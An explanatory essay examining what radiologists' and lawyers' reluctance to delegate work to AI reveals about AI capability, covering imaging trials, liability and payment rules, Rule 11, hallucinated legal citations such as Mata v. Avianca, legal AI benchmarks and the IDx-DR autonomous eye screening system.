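A radiologist, like a certified translator, signs the finished work and is responsible for it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story quotes him adding that it might take ten.

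Ten years have passed since Hinton's prediction, and the number of radiologists in the US has grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the talk, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The growth of the profession shows that the advice was bad, but it is weak evidence of how well AI reads images. Hinton now says that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

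In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford trained a neural network called CheXNet on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and tested it against four radiologists on 420 others. CheXNet was better at detecting pneumonia, with an F1 score of 0.435 against the radiologists' average of 0.387. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.) The result seemed to support the prediction, but the test covered only one disease, and the radiologists could not see the patients' histories. There were also no definitive diagnoses, so each reader was scored on agreement with the other readers. In a contest the next year, 19 radiologists were slightly more accurate than an AI model, but not by a statistically significant margin (*Phronesis of AI in radiology*, 2018).

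### Devices, jobs and pay

Radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,614 entries on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorized AI medical devices in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). That is more than 1,200 products, though some only sharpen images or take measurements. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every UK radiology department answered, found that 75% of departments used AI and 58% used it to help interpret images. A 2020 American College of Radiology survey found that about 30% of US radiologists used AI in their regular work, according to Radiology Business' *Only 30% of radiologists currently using artificial intelligence*.

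Radiologists are scarce and expensive. Their average US salary was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than the Royal College of Radiologists thinks it needs.

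Staff shortages give hospitals a strong reason to delegate scan reading to AI. UK hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourced reading, extra shifts and temporary staff, and about four-fifths of the doctors who run radiology departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of the shortages. Reluctance to give up work is therefore probably not why these departments still have people read their scans.

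### Narrow tools and unfamiliar hospitals

Many authorized tools check for a single finding, such as a clot in a lung artery. A radiologist reading the same scan has to report everything on it, including a tumor nobody was looking for. Running many narrow tools at once doesn't solve the problem, because their false alarms add up. If ten tools each wrongly flag 5% of healthy scans, and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag about 40% of healthy scans (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

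Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says that detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to check which detections are real (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The UK census supports this. Among departments that used AI to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters noticed no change in workload, 15% said it had risen and 13% said it had fallen. One radiologist described checking the AI's results on stroke scans, often finding them wrong, and then having to explain the disagreement in the report. Some departments had only recently installed their tools, so the benefits may come later.

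The tools are becoming broader. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray system that DeepHealth built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). In November the agency gave "breakthrough" status to Harrison.ai's software for drafting whole radiology reports. This status can speed up review but doesn't authorize sales.

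General-purpose models have also improved quickly on hard cases. Radiology's Last Exam, published in September 2025, is a set of 50 difficult diagnoses. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% two months later, and much stronger models have come out since, so these scores no longer show what the best AI can do.

Another reason for caution is that a model can do well where its developers tested it and worse elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. They also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which institution an X-ray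 came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the NIH images, so a model could score well partly by recognizing the hospital.

In 2022 Alice Yu and colleagues reviewed 86 published algorithms and found that 81% did worse on data from outside the institutions where they had been developed, and about a quarter did much worse. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published score and has to check each tool on its own scanners and patients. Until it has done so, it is reasonable for the hospital to refuse to rely on the tool, because it doesn't know how reliable the tool will be there. The American College of Radiology approved its first practice standard for imaging AI in 2026 and runs a registry that helps practices monitor how their tools perform.

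### Liability and payment

It is unclear who would be responsible if an AI working alone missed a tumor. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño flagged this accountability barrier in their task ratings. When a radiologist reads the scan, AI changes the radiologist's legal risk. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and no AI was involved, 56% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The share rose to 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it, and fell to 50% if the AI had missed it too.

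If real jurors think the same way, liability gives radiologists a reason both to keep the final decision and to agree with the AI's flags. A radiologist who accepts a doubtful flag may be protecting herself from a lawsuit, so her agreement is not clear evidence that she trusts the software.

Payment rules prevent delegation more directly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that let an AI read alone would lose that money even if the AI never made a mistake. The rules also affect radiologists' incomes. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, expects autonomous AI to cause "dramatic shifts in compensation" as breast imagers move to pay based mainly on work volume, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*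 (2026).

Payment can also encourage people to use software that doesn't help. Medicare began paying extra for an older kind of computer-aided detection in mammography, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without the software for about 324,000 women and found that it did not make radiologists more accurate. Anyone who judged the software by how many experts used it would have greatly overrated it.

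### The rest of the job

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that people who predicted the end of radiology confused the task of reading scans with the whole job. According to the census, UK consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, 16% in meetings where specialists discuss patients, and 10% advising other doctors and screening requests for scans. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that if AI takes over one or two of a doctor's tasks, the doctor will spend more time on the others.

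Demand has grown too. US radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and in the UK the number of complex scans has grown faster than the workforce for years. Both trends help explain why radiologists still have jobs, but not why they still read the scans themselves.

According to the census, the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32% of the number it needs, which implies that it needs about 7,200 and has about 4,900. If AI took over all the reporting and the other 52% of the work stayed the same, about 3,800 consultants would be enough. Some would have to spend time supervising the software, but the shortage would probably disappear. Hospitals have not come close to delegating all their reporting, so the limits must lie in the AI, in the rules or in the difficulty of combining AI with human readers.

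### How radiologists use AI advice

A good radiologist working with a good AI should read scans better than either alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists recruited through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, a network trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave the probability of each possible abnormality. The history included the referring doctor's reasons for the scan and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

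The team ran the experiment in three ways, according to *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyzes the data. In the largest group, 159 radiologists read different cases under each condition. Another 33 read the same cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. The researchers scored readers against the average judgment of five board-certified chest specialists with at least ten years' experience. A reader who spotted something all five missed would lose points, but most chest conditions have no definitive test.

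By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

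Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. Seeing a shadow on the X-ray that is nine times as likely in patients with the condition raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the AI reports 50% because it detected the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she counts the shadow a second time, she multiplies the odds by nine again and reaches 90%. If she also gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies by three, the square root of nine, and reaches 75%.

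The researchers proved that if radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its advice would still make them more accurate. The advice can be harmful when they count the same evidence twice. The researchers concluded that most patients should get their diagnosis either from a radiologist without AI or from the AI alone, and only a minority from a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The radiologists underused an AI that outperformed most of them, so their reluctance was a poor guide to its ability on this task. But the conclusion is specific to one older AI model, and the researchers think training might help people use its advice better.

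Radiologists can also trust AI too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of 40 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that physicians were about 35 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong. However, physicians who saw no AI advice were about equally inaccurate on the cases the AI got wrong, so the gap is probably there because those cases were harder.

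Radiologists may also have social reasons to ignore AI advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with AI recommendations and told them an evaluator would help choose whom to rehire. When workers knew the evaluator could see how often they followed the AI, they switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They feared that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. A radiologist whose department tracks how often she overrides the software may feel the same pressure, though the workers in this study were not radiologists.

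### Clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to examine how radiologists respond to AI flags on real patients' scans. The AI is an FDA-cleared tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It moves scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist where to look. A large academic health system introduced the tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and the study covers 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists.

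Radiologists agreed with the tool in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned from experience that the positive findings were usually right, or may have gradually stopped questioning them.

Radiologists might reject only 12% of the tool's flags because the tool is accurate or because they check its flags carelessly. Suppose 15% of scans show a clot and the tool finds 88% of the clots. If it correctly clears 86% of the other scans, the average in published studies of such tools, then 47% of its flags are false alarms, and a radiologist who rejects only 12% of flags is accepting many false alarms. If it correctly clears 98%, about 11% of its flags are false alarms, and rejecting 12% is about right.

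Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Because they all used the same tool, differences this large probably come more from the radiologists than from the AI. Those who examined a moderate share of the alerts agreed with the tool 91% of the time, compared with 81% for those who examined very few or very many. Some seem to have ignored the tool, while others seem to have checked it closely.

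The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and patients' death rates hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the researchers have not yet separated the tool's effect from other changes over the same years. The radiologists still read and signed every scan.

### Trials that removed a human reader

In most European breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need only one reader. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022 to two groups. In one group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk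 images. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in 2025, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the two-year follow-up in 2026:

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
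| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better check because they include those the readers missed. Their rate was lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out AI-supported reading being worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance.

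No woman in MASAI got a result from software alone, so the trial tested a division of labor rather than full delegation. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, gives a better idea of what AI could do by itself. In 2023 Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported on 55,581 women whose mammograms two radiologists and an AI all read separately. The two radiologists together would have found 250 cancers, and the AI alone 246. Radiologists discussed every suspicious case before recalling a woman, so people still decided which flags to act on.

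In late 2021, Denmark's Capital Region began using one reader instead of two for mammograms that AI rated low-risk. In 2024, Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues compared the results with those from before the change. The reading workload had fallen by a third, and radiologists were finding more cancers and recalling fewer healthy women. In the US, usually only one radiologist reads each screening mammogram, so the same software could reduce the reading only by replacing that radiologist. That would need much stronger evidence and would conflict with payment rules.

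A few systems work without a human reader, as some AI systems for eye screening do. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A person reads any X-ray the system can't classify with confidence.

In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, using three chest specialists' readings as the standard. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. But it flagged many normal X-rays too, and would have cleared only 120, or 7.8% of the total. Most patients in the study had something abnormal. If 80% of the X-rays had been normal, as may happen in general practice, it would have cleared about 22%.

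The Danish study shows why a system can be safe enough to work alone but still save radiologists little work. Oxipit can set the threshold so that the software almost never clears an abnormal X-ray, but then it also sends most of the normal ones to a radiologist. The share of X-rays reported without a human would therefore be low, even though the AI found more of the abnormal ones than the radiologists had.

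### What an observer would have inferred

In 2017 radiologists delegated almost nothing to AI, which correctly suggested that it was not ready to replace them. This was a better guide than CheXNet's score. AI could match radiologists at spotting one disease on a fixed set of images, but Zech's results the following year showed how badly such a model could do at a new hospital. It would have been wrong, though, to conclude that AI had no useful ability.

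By 2022, radiologists' refusal to delegate was only a partly reliable guide to what AI could do. They still had good reasons to worry about inconsistent performance, and about a third of the flags from a new clot detector might be rejected in its first year. But the MASAI trial, which was finishing recruitment, would show that AI could safely replace many second readings in breast screening, and Agarwal's experiment found that radiologists underused a system that was more accurate than most of them.

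In 2026 AI is in three-quarters of UK radiology departments, but radiologists still read almost every scan. AI can read much of screening mammography and some normal chest X-rays without a person. There is less evidence that it can do the whole job of reading any scan for any abnormality, because the evidence for AI is strongest on narrow tasks and the newest general models have had little testing in hospitals. Radiologists' refusal to delegate doesn't by itself show how far AI falls short, since in the US the payment rules would keep them reading scans however good the AI became.

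Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognize the machine's mistakes. For example, the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions most often. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, they would now have fewer people able to judge whether AI had surpassed them, as he predicted.

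## Why lawyers still sign court filings

Lawyers, like American radiologists, work under rules that require a person at one step of the job, however good the software is. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer on the case to sign every written filing, and people without a lawyer sign for themselves. According to Florida Justice's summary, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer who signs certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the filing has no improper purpose and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Judges can fine or otherwise sanction signers who break the rule.

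### What the signature certifies

Under Rule 11, a lawyer may sign a brief that a junior colleague or an AI wrote, but must read it first. An earlier version of the rule stated that a signature certified that the signer had read the document. According to the committee notes reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the committee removed that sentence as unnecessary because the signer's other duties obviously require reading the document. A lawyer who files an AI's brief unread therefore breaks the rule even if the brief is flawless, although nobody is likely to notice. In effect, lawyers may use AI to draft a filing under their supervision but may not delegate the filing to it.

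Sincerely trusting a chatbot does not excuse a signer from making a reasonable inquiry before filing. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this inquiry must be reasonable by an objective standard, even when the signer is a client.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organization, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The duties include competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty toward courts and supervision, according to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers.

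Lawyers have to sign filings and meet these duties however good or bad AI is at legal work, so their signatures are not evidence of what AI can do.

How much lawyers check a filing before signing it could be better evidence of AI capability than the signature itself. The American Bar Association wrote that the level of verification a lawyer needs depends on the tool and the task, according to a guide to court sanctions from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Lawyers with a more reliable tool may therefore be able to check less without breaching their duties. But a signed brief doesn't show how long its author spent checking it.

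Courts have been adding rules on AI while the models have improved. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to one set of court rules, under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist. An interviewee told TechNewsWorld that more than 300 federal judges have adopted orders or local rules on the use of AI in filings. The courts were responding to how lawyers used AI, so the added rules don't show that it has become worse at law since 2023.

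### English courts

England has no exact equivalent of Rule 11, but its courts reach a similar result through lawyers' professional duties. In June 2025 the High Court ruled in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The law also reserves some work, such as speaking for a client in court, for authorized people.

The regulator has nevertheless licensed Garfield AI, a law firm where AI does the work of helping businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. In June 2026 it beat a team of a solicitor and a barrister in open court, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026). A single win is weak evidence of ability, because the client may have had the better case. The licensing is more revealing, since Australia has no equivalent licensed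 firm although its lawyers can buy the same models.

English lawyers also make the mistakes that the rules are meant to prevent. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have decided to delegate the research to an AI.

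### A brief with six invented cases

The best-known American example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, which Damien Charlotin summarizes in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, one of the passenger's lawyers researched the reply with ChatGPT because his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. The resulting brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

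The lawyer who did the research was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the court ordered both lawyers to supply copies. They stood by the citations, which ChatGPT had made up, and filed what they said were the opinions, which it had also written.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith. He punished them for the original error, for failing to ensure that their filings were accurate, and for defending the fabricated cases after others had questioned them.

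Breunig's argument assumes that experts stop checking only after they have seen enough good results. This lawyer had some 30 years' experience but had never used ChatGPT for legal research before. A record of what experts delegate would still have counted the lawyer's reliance on ChatGPT as evidence that it could do federal legal research.

Experts can also keep delegating after seeing the AI fail. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent and promised not to repeat the mistake. He then did it again, and in April the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned him.

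Fake citations are cheap to catch. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and the AI invents one in a thousand. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour takes two minutes to confirm that each case exists, checking them all costs $200. There is about a 2% chance that at least one is fake, so the check is worth doing if a fake citation would cost the lawyer more than about $10,000 in penalties, lost clients and embarrassment. The largest penalty or fee award against lawyers in the US part of Charlotin's database was $110,204. Software can make the check nearly free. One tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Lawyers who skip the check therefore rely on AI too much, because they accept output that a quick check would have rejected.

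### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It includes warnings as well as fines, but leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about.

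Lawyers account for a minority of the entries. Vaquill AI analyzed the 1,492 US entries in the file as of October 12 and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The pattern is similar in the UK, where the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of 100 confirmed or suspected cases. Of these, 64% involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers or law firms (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). People without lawyers are like Breunig's novices. Many can't afford a lawyer and can't judge a legal argument, so their reliance on AI is weak evidence of its ability.

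The counts don't show how often AI fails, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with it. They depend on how many filings involve AI, what share of those contain invented material, and what share of the errors a court catches and discusses. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Lawyers' use of AI is unlikely to have grown fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Part of the rise probably came about because judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for fake cases, and because Charlotin only started the database in April 2025.

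The quarterly number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, though late additions may raise that figure. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he thinks there are not that many cases overall. Better checking could also explain it. Courts often rule months after a filing, so the latest figures partly reflect older models.

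Errors that are harder to find may not be becoming less common. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A citation check would not catch the concessions or the dropped arguments, and may miss the decisions that were set aside. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice a needless concession.

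Products made for lawyers have the same weakness. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. In an April 2026 case before the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from Thomson Reuters.

### Testing AI on legal work

Unlike the database, which contains only failures, direct tests also count successes, and some compare AI with lawyers. *VLAIR*, a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared four AI products with lawyers from one firm on 200 US legal research questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The products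 scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers 69%.

Lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, especially where a question required understanding context or drawing several sources together in a judgment. They lost points for short answers that left out elements the graders wanted, though a client might prefer a short answer. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. Those margins would imply an overall lead of about 21 points instead of the 5 to 9 in the total scores, which are a safer guide. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one of those tested is a Vals AI customer.

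A September 2025 study of contract drafting also found that AI performed about as well as the lawyers. The lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, compared with 70% for the best lawyer and 73.3% for the best AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro (LawNext, 2025). The study used 30 tasks, so Gemini beat the best lawyer by one task.

Newer tests are stricter. *Legal Research Bench*, another Vals AI project, has 413 questions that practicing attorneys wrote around new sets of facts (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Agents can search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer counts as correct only if it meets all of about nine criteria and all its citations are valid. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct, or 85.4% with partial credit. Without search tools, it got only 8.7% fully correct, so the result depends on both the model and its tools. Agents did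 worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities.

Scores have since risen. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the public ranking with 55.77% (Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*), which corresponds to 116 correct answers on the benchmark's 208-question test set. The two models tied for second got 115. The paper's scores cover all 413 questions, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.

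Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built a test of longer assignments in which an agent produces legal work from supplied files. On Vals AI's version, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon was the best model in November 2026. It met 96.3% of the criteria overall, but it met every criterion on only 27.1% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 met every criterion on 5% of tasks, so a lawyer's opinion of AI may depend heavily on which product the firm bought. Two other AI models graded the work.

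| Test | Best AI | Lawyers | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research, 2025 | 78% | 69% | Weighted score with partial credit |
| Contract drafting, 2025 | 73.3% | 56.7% (best lawyer 70%) | Reliable first drafts |
| Legal Research Bench, November 2026 | 55.8% | None reported | Answers that meet every criterion |
| Harvey's benchmark, November 2026 | 27.1% | None reported | Assignments that meet every criterion |

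The lower half of the table doesn't show whether lawyers still outperform AI, because nobody reports how often a lawyer working alone would meet every criterion. The lawyers in the 2025 research test often left something out, so they might do badly too. The tests do show why a lawyer would read an AI's work before relying on it. An assignment that meets 96% of its requirements can look finished, and the reviewer has to find the few things that are missing.

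AI has done well when experts compare its whole answers with human ones. Sixteen law professors answered 40 student questions about contract law, then graded human and AI answers without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers (Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). But explaining contract law to a student is easier than advising a client, because the teacher doesn't need to investigate the facts.

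### Surveys of lawyers

Companies that sell software or information to lawyers paid for most surveys of lawyers' AI use. *State of AI in Legal* (2026), from the contract software company Ironclad, covers 822 people in law firms and corporate legal departments. The share of respondents who used AI for legal work was 74% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and 92% in 2026. AI improved throughout that period, so the dip in 2025 probably reflects a different mix of respondents. Respondents ranked contract review as the use with the most impact.

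The ABA, which has no AI product to sell, put AI use among all lawyers at 30% in 2024, less than half of Ironclad's figure for the same year. Wolters Kluwer, a legal publisher and software company, found that 76% of lawyers and other legal staff inside companies used generative AI at least weekly, against 68% at law firms, according to a compilation by Vaquill AI. Both groups can buy the same models, but their incentives differ. A company saves money when its own staff do legal work faster, while a firm that bills by the hour may lose revenue. The two groups also do different kinds of work, which could by itself explain the eight-point gap.

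Other surveys measure reliance even more loosely. Nearly 70% of lawyers surveyed by the legal research company Bloomberg Law use AI in legal research (Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025)). In a survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, 15% of lawyers at large UK commercial firms said they were completely dependent on AI to do their jobs (LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026)). Lawyers could truthfully give that answer whether they read every line of the AI's work or none of it.

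These figures don't show which tasks lawyers refuse to give AI, or how much they change its drafts. Firms' policies are an unreliable guide too, because according to the TechNewsWorld interviewee, over 68% of legal professionals admitted to using an unapproved AI tool in the past year.

### Tasks kept by rule and by choice

Lawyers keep some tasks because a rule requires it and others because they or their clients prefer it. The table separates the two.

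| Task | Why a lawyer does it | Could better AI change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a federal court filing | Rule 11 | No, it would take a new rule |
| Speaking for a client in court | Licensing laws | No, it would take a new law |
| Checking a filing's citations | Rule 11, which leaves the method open | Partly, because a reliable tool needs less checking |
| Research, first drafts and contract review | The lawyer's or client's choice | Yes |
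| Deciding what to argue or concede | Mostly the lawyer's judgment, within the client's instructions | Yes |

Only the tasks in the last three rows can provide evidence of AI's ability. Rule 11's signature requirement stayed the same while AI went from inventing the cases in *Mata* to matching lawyers on research questions, and the share of lawyers using it for research and drafting grew. Lawyers' growing use of AI is therefore better evidence of its ability than their continued signatures, even if the vendors' surveys exaggerate how fast that use grew.

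Lawyers' choices also depend on more than the quality of AI's work. A lawyer may keep a contract away from AI to protect a client's confidential information, or because the firm bills by the hour. Like the professional in the first section who counted an AI's errors double, a lawyer may fear an AI's mistake more than her own, particularly since a judge may name her in a published decision.

Lawyers have good reason to keep deciding what to concede, since even the strongest models in Harvey's tests sometimes got it wrong. Harvey expects lawyers to follow a "delegate and review pattern" (Harvey), in which they supervise the AI's work. Law firms could track how much lawyers correct the AI's drafts, as translation agencies do. This record could show the AI improving even if a lawyer still signed every brief.

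## Medical decisions made without a clinician's approval

Federal court filings and US radiology reports need a person's signature whether or not AI could do the work alone. Regulators have dropped that requirement for a few medical decisions, and researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment. If doctors begin delegating a task soon after its signature rule ends, the rule was probably what was stopping them, since the software has hardly changed. Otherwise, something else is stopping them.

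The US has two cases of AI making medical decisions without a clinician's approval. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which tests the eyes of people with diabetes without a clinician interpreting the results. In 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions.

### An eye test in the family doctor's office

About a third of people with diabetes have diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Screening and early treatment can cut the risk of blindness by about 56%, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. But only half of US patients with poorly controlled diabetes were getting screened around 2018, according to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*. Screening usually meant a separate visit to an eye specialist, whom some patients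 could not afford or reach.

IDx-DR is software that checks photographs of a patient's eyes, taken by trained staff at an ordinary clinic. Within minutes it reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized in any specialty. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. A specialist still examines everyone the software refers, but patients it clears go home without seeing one and rely on its result until their next screening.

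The trial behind the authorization, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of the participants' eyes, including scans of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded them. By that standard, 198 participants, or 23.8%, had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR flagged 87.2% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). The targets were 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target. The system got usable images from 96.1% of people.

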